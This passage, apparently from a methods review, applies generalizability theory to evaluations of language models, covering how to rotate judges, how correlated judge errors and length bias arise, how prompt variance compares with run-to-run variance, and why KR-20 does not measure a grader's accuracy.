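Zhu and colleagues treat their judges as a fixed panel and define a system's true score as the panel's average. Five models answered each of the 80 questions ten times, and the same five models judged every answer. Zhu and colleagues analysed each system separately, so their judge component combines general strictness with the judges' attitudes to that system. The variance of a system's average score is

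σ²(i)/n + σ²(g)/(nm) + σ²(e)/(nmK) + [σ²(j)/K] × (K_tot − K)/(K_tot − 1)

n is the number of questions, m the number of responses to each, and K the number of judges drawn from a panel of K_tot. The component g reflects differences between responses to the same question, and e is the residual, including interactions. The final fraction is 1 for a single judge and 0 for the whole panel, because the panel's average is the quantity being estimated.

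The components for one of the systems, Qwen 2.5 7B, show why a source's share of the variance depends on which score one has in mind:

| Component | Variance of one score | Share (%) | Variance of the average, 80 questions and one judge | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 1.530 | 36 | .0191 | 2 |
| Response | .266 | 6 | .0033 | under 1 |
| Judge | .947 | 22 | .9465 | 96 |
| Residual | 1.486 | 35 | .0186 | 2 |

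Questions are the largest source of variance in a single score. Averaging over 80 questions divides every variance component except the judge's by 80, because the same judge marks them all. The judge therefore accounts for more than 94 per cent of the variance of a one-judge average for all five systems. Averaging is also why the coefficient for 30 questions and one judge can be .46 when systems account for only 4.5 per cent of single-score variance on MT-Bench in Anand's study.

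Suppose an evaluator can afford five verdicts per question, or 400 in all. Leaving aside the question term, which is the same for every scheme, the variances for Qwen are as follows:

- All five judges mark one response: (5 × .266 + 1.486) / 400 = .0070
- A randomly chosen judge marks each of five responses: (.266 + .947 + 1.486) / 400 = .0067
- The five judges take turns, one response each: (.266 + 1.486) / 400 = .0044

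Having all the judges mark the same response leaves other responses unsampled. Random assignment may give a strict judge more than its share of the responses. Rotation avoids both problems and has 35 per cent less variance than random assignment. The reduction is only about 9 per cent when the question term of .0191 is included, which brings the totals to .0259 for random assignment and .0235 for rotation. The comparison also accounts only for the number of verdicts, although random assignment and rotation need five responses per question instead of one.

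Most of the benefit comes from using several judges instead of one. With one response and one verdict per question, a single judge for the whole test gives a variance of .99. Assigning the same 80 verdicts to five judges at random gives .053, and rotating the judges gives .041. The standard error falls from about one point on the ten-point scale to a fifth of a point, with no extra verdicts. The questions need shuffling first, or a judge might receive mostly questions of one type.

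Zhu and colleagues also tested how often the top-ranked system differed from the panel's. With a single judge, it differed in about half of the trials, and extra responses did not help. With rotation and 50 verdicts per question, it differed in 0.2 per cent of trials. As in Messing's test of interval coverage, results were checked against the average of the same judges, so rotation was bound to do well with enough data.

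### New judges and shared biases

Rotation removes each judge's difference from the panel's average, but doesn't show how another panel would mark. If the five judges are a sample of those an evaluator might have used, the error variance must include the judge component again. For Qwen, this adds about .24 to the variance of .0235, which raises the standard error from .15 to about .5 points. Zhu and colleagues also found that Gemini 3 Flash, the most lenient judge on MT-Bench, was one of the harshest on MindEval, a benchmark of mental-health conversations, so an evaluator can't measure a judge's strictness on one benchmark and use it to correct scores on all others.

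Rotating judges across questions is still useful when judges are a random facet and the goal is to rank systems. With Anand's nine-judge variance components and 80 questions, one judge gives a coefficient of about .54. Five judges who each mark every answer give .81 but require five times as many verdicts. If the five take turns, and the same judge marks a given question for every system, the coefficient is about .76 with no more verdicts than one judge would give. An evaluator who can collect only one verdict per answer therefore has little reason to use a single judge.

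These calculations assume that judges' preferences are independent, but two studies suggest they are not. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine judges from seven model families classify the logical relation between pairs of sentences. The average correlation between two judges' errors was .39. By a standard formula, nine such judges are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × .39), or about 2.2, independent judges, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above about 2.6. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten open-weight judges are equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones and finds that changing the model family does not eliminate the shared errors.

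Both results concern errors on individual items. When systems are compared, errors that affect every system equally cancel, so the loss may be smaller. A preference that the judges share, such as one for longer answers, does not cancel, and neither a larger panel nor rotation would remove it. Anand found that response length explained 13 to 17 per cent of the variance between systems on the public benchmarks. On the news summaries, going from ten items and one judge to 50 items and nine judges raised the coefficient from .71 to .96, but the rank correlation with human experts rose only from .60 to .71.

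## Separating prompt wording from repeated runs: creative tasks and a checklist grader

In Anand's study, several judges each marked every answer three times, so Anand could measure how much the judges disagreed with one another and how much each judge's marks varied on the same answer. Many studies of prompts measure neither kind of variation. They try each prompt once and treat any change in the score as an effect of the prompt, although part of it is random variation between runs.

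### Ten prompts, a hundred runs each

In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) gave 12 language models a standard creativity test that asks for unusual uses of an everyday object, here a plastic bottle. They wrote ten prompts and ran each one 100 times on each model, for 12,000 responses in all. An automated scorer rated the originality of each idea from 1 to 5. A response's originality is the average rating of its ideas, and its fluency is the number of ideas.

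Haase and colleagues fit a linear mixed model by REML, and a G study would use the same model. It has effects for the language model, the prompt and their interaction, plus a residual, which can be identified as variation between replicates because there are 100 runs. The paper never mentions generalizability theory, and its warning about one-run designs comes from social psychology.

| Source of variance | Originality, all ten prompts (%) | Originality, baseline and four minor changes (%) | Fluency, all ten prompts (%) |
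|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 40.94 | 66 | 51.25 |
| Prompt | 36.43 | 10 | 4.22 |
| Model × prompt | 12.07 | 6 | 10.83 |
| Repeated runs | 10.56 | 18 | 33.70 |

The prompt share of 36.43 per cent reflects changes in strategy as well as wording. Five of the ten prompts use a different strategy from the baseline, such as telling the model that it is the most creative person on the planet. Another four make minor changes to the phrasing, format, order of information or spelling. The middle column of the table repeats the calculation for the baseline and these four, using the averages and standard deviations that Haase and colleagues publish for each model and prompt. With these five prompts, the prompt share falls to about 10 per cent. Even that is probably too high for pure paraphrase, because the rephrased prompt also adds a request for ideas "that go beyond typical uses". As on MMLU, the share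 depends on which prompts count as admissible.

The 100 runs make it possible to work out what a one-run study would have found. If the ten prompts were each run once on a single model, the spread of the ten scores would include the prompt effect, the interaction and the noise between runs. On average, noise would make up 10.56 / (36.43 + 12.07 + 10.56), or 18 per cent, of the apparent prompt effect on originality, and 33.70 / (4.22 + 10.83 + 33.70), or 69 per cent, of the apparent effect on fluency. If the 12 models were each run once on a single prompt, noise would make up 17 per cent of the apparent differences between models in originality and 35 per cent in fluency.

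When a study tests every prompt on every model but runs each combination only once, it can't separate the noise from the interaction between model and prompt. An analysis of variance can still subtract the two together from the main effects, so the estimates for models and prompts remain unbiased. An analyst who skips the subtraction and takes the variance of the prompts' average fluency over the 12 models would get 4.22 + (10.83 + 33.70)/12, or 7.9, almost twice the real prompt component of 4.22.

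The figure of 33.70 per cent averages over very different models. The published standard deviations imply that GPT 5.1 alone contributes about 60 per cent of the run-to-run variance in fluency, and that GPT 5.1 and two versions of Qwen 3 235B together contribute more than 90 per cent. The standard deviation of GPT 5.1's idea count was 188 with one of the prompts, while Gemini 3 Pro's never exceeded three with any prompt. A single pooled component therefore hides the fact that one run is nearly enough to estimate Gemini 3 Pro's idea count but almost useless for estimating GPT 5.1's.

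The variance components also help decide how to divide a fixed number of calls between prompts and repeated runs. If the aim is to rank models, and the prompts are interchangeable with others of the same kinds, ten calls per model give a generalizability coefficient of .95 for originality with ten different prompts, but .76 with ten runs of one prompt. For fluency, the coefficients are .92 and .78. Each new prompt also adds a new run, so it reduces the error from both prompts and runs.

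Haase and colleagues used only one object, plastic bottles, and one scoring program, so any advantage a model has with either counts as a real difference between models. The program tended to give longer ideas higher originality scores, but Gemini 3 Pro still ranked first after a correction for length.

### What language models write about brands

*Where Does the Noise Come From?* (Żatuchin, 2026) explicitly uses generalizability theory to study how language models describe brands. Companies want this information, and the usual practice is to ask each question about five times and average the results. Żatuchin, whose company sells such measurements, asked three models about 20 brands in eight languages with 15 prompts. A classifier scored each answer's sentiment towards the brand from −1 to 1, so the study measures tone, not whether a model recommends the brand.

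Most combinations ran only once. On the full set of 12,933 answers, 69.3 per cent of the variance ended up in a remainder that mixes interactions with noise. But three of the prompts, which are paraphrases of one request to describe the brand, ran about five times in each combination of brand, language and model. On those 7,173 answers Żatuchin could split the remainder:

- Repeated runs: 34.8 per cent
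- Language: 32.0 per cent
- Specific combinations of brand, language, model and wording: 29.6 per cent
- Model: 1.7 per cent
- Brand: 1.6 per cent
- Wording alone: 0.3 per cent

Wording may still matter despite the last figure, which covers only three paraphrases. Part of the 29.6 per cent may also come from wordings that suit one brand or language better than another. The language component is hard to interpret too, because one classifier scored all eight languages. If it tends to rate Polish text as more negative than English text, that tendency contributes to the 32.0 per cent.

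Repeated runs are the largest source of variance in a single answer, but adding more of them does little to reduce error. Starting from five paraphrases with five runs each, in one language and on one model, another 25 calls reduce the relative error variance by about 5 per cent if used for more runs and by 20 per cent if used for more paraphrases. With eight languages, three models and 15 paraphrases, the coefficient for ranking brands is still only .35, and running everything 20 times would raise it to .37. The brands barely differ on this measure, since 92 per cent of all answers scored as exactly neutral.

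### Repeats that were copies

Repeated calls can also fail to produce new runs if a cache returns stored responses. This happened at first in Anand's study of judges, where the gateway that passed requests to the models stored each response and returned it when the same request arrived again. In 99.8 per cent of cases the repeated verdicts were byte-for-byte identical, and the variance between runs came out as zero.

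Each stored verdict was still one random draw, and the analysis counted that randomness as part of the interaction between system, item and judge. The total error of a one-run evaluation would have come out right, but a D study would have wrongly indicated that repeated runs don't help and that judges never contradict themselves. Anand discovered the fault because the logs contained an identifier for every response, and the repeats had the same one.

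### A reliability coefficient with no grader in it

It is harder to notice the fault when a coefficient seems to measure the grader but nobody has varied the grader. In an experiment from September 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 marked short answers to questions such as how a refrigerator moves heat out of its interior. Each question had a checklist of ten elements. The experimenter built every answer from a random selection of those elements, and so knew the correct verdict on each. The experiment used one judge with one prompt and produced usable verdicts on 180 answers.

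*KR-20*, the Kuder–Richardson formula 20, is a standard measure of internal consistency for yes-or-no items. It is high when answers that contain one element of the checklist also tend to contain the others:

KR-20 = [K / (K − 1)] × [1 − Σp(1 − p) / s²]

Here K is the number of elements, p is the share of answers credited with an element, and s² is the variance of the total scores. The formula gives the generalizability coefficient of a design that crosses answers with elements, with elements as the only facet.

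KR-20 was .5223 on the judge's verdicts and .5231 on the correct verdicts, which contain no grading errors. The .5231 follows almost entirely from how the experimenter built the answers. Each element was present in about 55 per cent of them, and the totals had a standard deviation of 2.16, which gives (10/9) × (1 − 2.475/4.67), or .52.

The judge made mistakes on 4.72 per cent of the elements. If each checklist line had kept its own error rate but the mistakes had been independent, KR-20 would have dropped to about .48. But the mistakes tended to occur in the same answers, and errors that occur together raise KR-20 just as consistency does. KR-20 therefore does not show how accurate the judge was, whether its value is high or low.

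A simulation kept the error rate at 4.72 per cent and changed only how much the answers differed in completeness. KR-20 was .01 when every answer had the same chance of containing each element, and .68 when that chance ranged from 10 to 90 per cent between answers. Two graders can get nearly the same coefficient with very different error rates. One that was wrong on 10 per cent of the elements scored .45, and one that was wrong on 20 per cent scored .46 because the answers it graded were more varied.

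### Why the spread of the objects matters

Every coefficient in generalizability theory depends on spread in the same way, because the variance of the objects appears in both the numerator and the denominator. In the writing test, a variance of .25 between students and a relative error variance of .09 gave a coefficient of .74. If the same raters marked the same tasks for a more uniform class, with a variance of .05, the coefficient would be

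.05 / (.05 + .09) = .36

The raters are no less accurate than before. The minimum detectable difference, which does not include the variance of the objects, would be the same for both classes.

Żatuchin (2026), in *The Dice Roll Method*, scored Gemini's answers by the number of brands they named, on a logarithmic scale, with questions as the objects of measurement. Across 250 different questions, the variance between questions was .378 and the variance between runs of the same question was .069. Across five versions of a single question about Valentine's gifts, the variance between runs was similar, at .082, but the variance between versions was only .006. With five runs of each question or version, the coefficient is .96 for the first set and .27 for the second, although the 95 per cent interval for the second extends from zero to .52.

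To reach .8, the error variance must be a quarter of the object variance, so the number of runs must be four times the run variance divided by the object variance. This gives one run for the 250 questions and about 56 for the five versions, so no fixed number of runs can suit both. An earlier version of the paper recommended fixed numbers, but Żatuchin withdrew them after finding that they came from synthetic data.

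Model comparisons run into the same problem when the models become more alike. When Anand kept only ten current frontier models, in their various prompt configurations, the share of MT-Bench variance due to systems fell from 4.5 to 2.8 per cent. On the questions Anand had picked to separate systems, it fell from 16.6 to 1.9 per cent.

A low coefficient of this kind correctly reflects that similar systems are harder to separate, so it is a mistake to blame the grader for it. If a rule rejects any judge with a coefficient below .7, whether a judge passes depends partly on which answers it happened to receive.

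### Measuring the grader itself

An evaluator can check a grader by comparing its verdicts with correct labels. The checklist judge accepted 10.4 per cent of the absent elements and rejected only 0.1 per cent of the present ones, so it was too lenient by about half an element per answer. KR-20 could not detect this leniency, which matters when answers must reach a pass mark.

Without correct labels, the evaluator can estimate how much variance the wording of the grading instructions contributes by paraphrasing them while keeping the answers and the checklist the same. Repeating the same prompt does not measure this variance. In an earlier pilot with 20 answers, the judge gave identical scores in two runs, so a coefficient based on repeats would have been 1.00 even if another wording had changed every score.

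The checklist experiment identified this missing facet but did not measure it, and only simulated a study with three wordings. The simulated estimates were right on average but varied widely, with a standard deviation of about .18 when the true wording component was also about .18. Three wordings are too few for the same reason that three judges were too few for AILuminate.

Other researchers have varied the instructions given to real graders. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) used paraphrases checked for equal meaning and found that they changed verdicts and, in some settings, reversed the ranking of models. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had language models mark school essays with an original and a paraphrased rubric, then ranked the judges from harshest to most lenient under each. The rank correlation between the two rubrics was .89 for essays in Portuguese but only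 .56 for essays in English. A correction for strictness estimated under one wording of the English rubric may therefore fail under another.

Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, varied the instructions and also repeated every setup unchanged. GPT-4.1 chose between the same two responses to each of 500 Arena-Hard prompts at temperature zero, which should remove most randomness. An unchanged rerun still altered the outcome (a win for either side or a tie) on 21.2 per cent of the prompts, while instructions that put accuracy first altered it on 26.9 per cent. With one run of each setup, an evaluator would have attributed the full 26.9 per cent to the instructions. But reruns of the two setups altered 20.2 per cent of outcomes on average, so the rate with changed instructions was only 6.7 points higher than with reruns alone.

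A version that called for a verdict without reasoning had a much larger effect, an excess of 28.2 points. It was also more consistent, with only 5.6 per cent of outcomes changing on a rerun, but it produced far more ties. Yorke's versions change several instructions at once, so the excess is not an effect of wording alone. The percentages are also not variance components.

How much the reruns matter depends on the object of measurement. Between the first two runs of the standard setup, 56 outcomes moved towards one model and 49 towards the other, so the changes nearly cancelled and the overall score moved by only about one point out of 100. That is a small error when comparing the two models, but if the individual verdicts were used as training labels, about one label in five would change on a second run.
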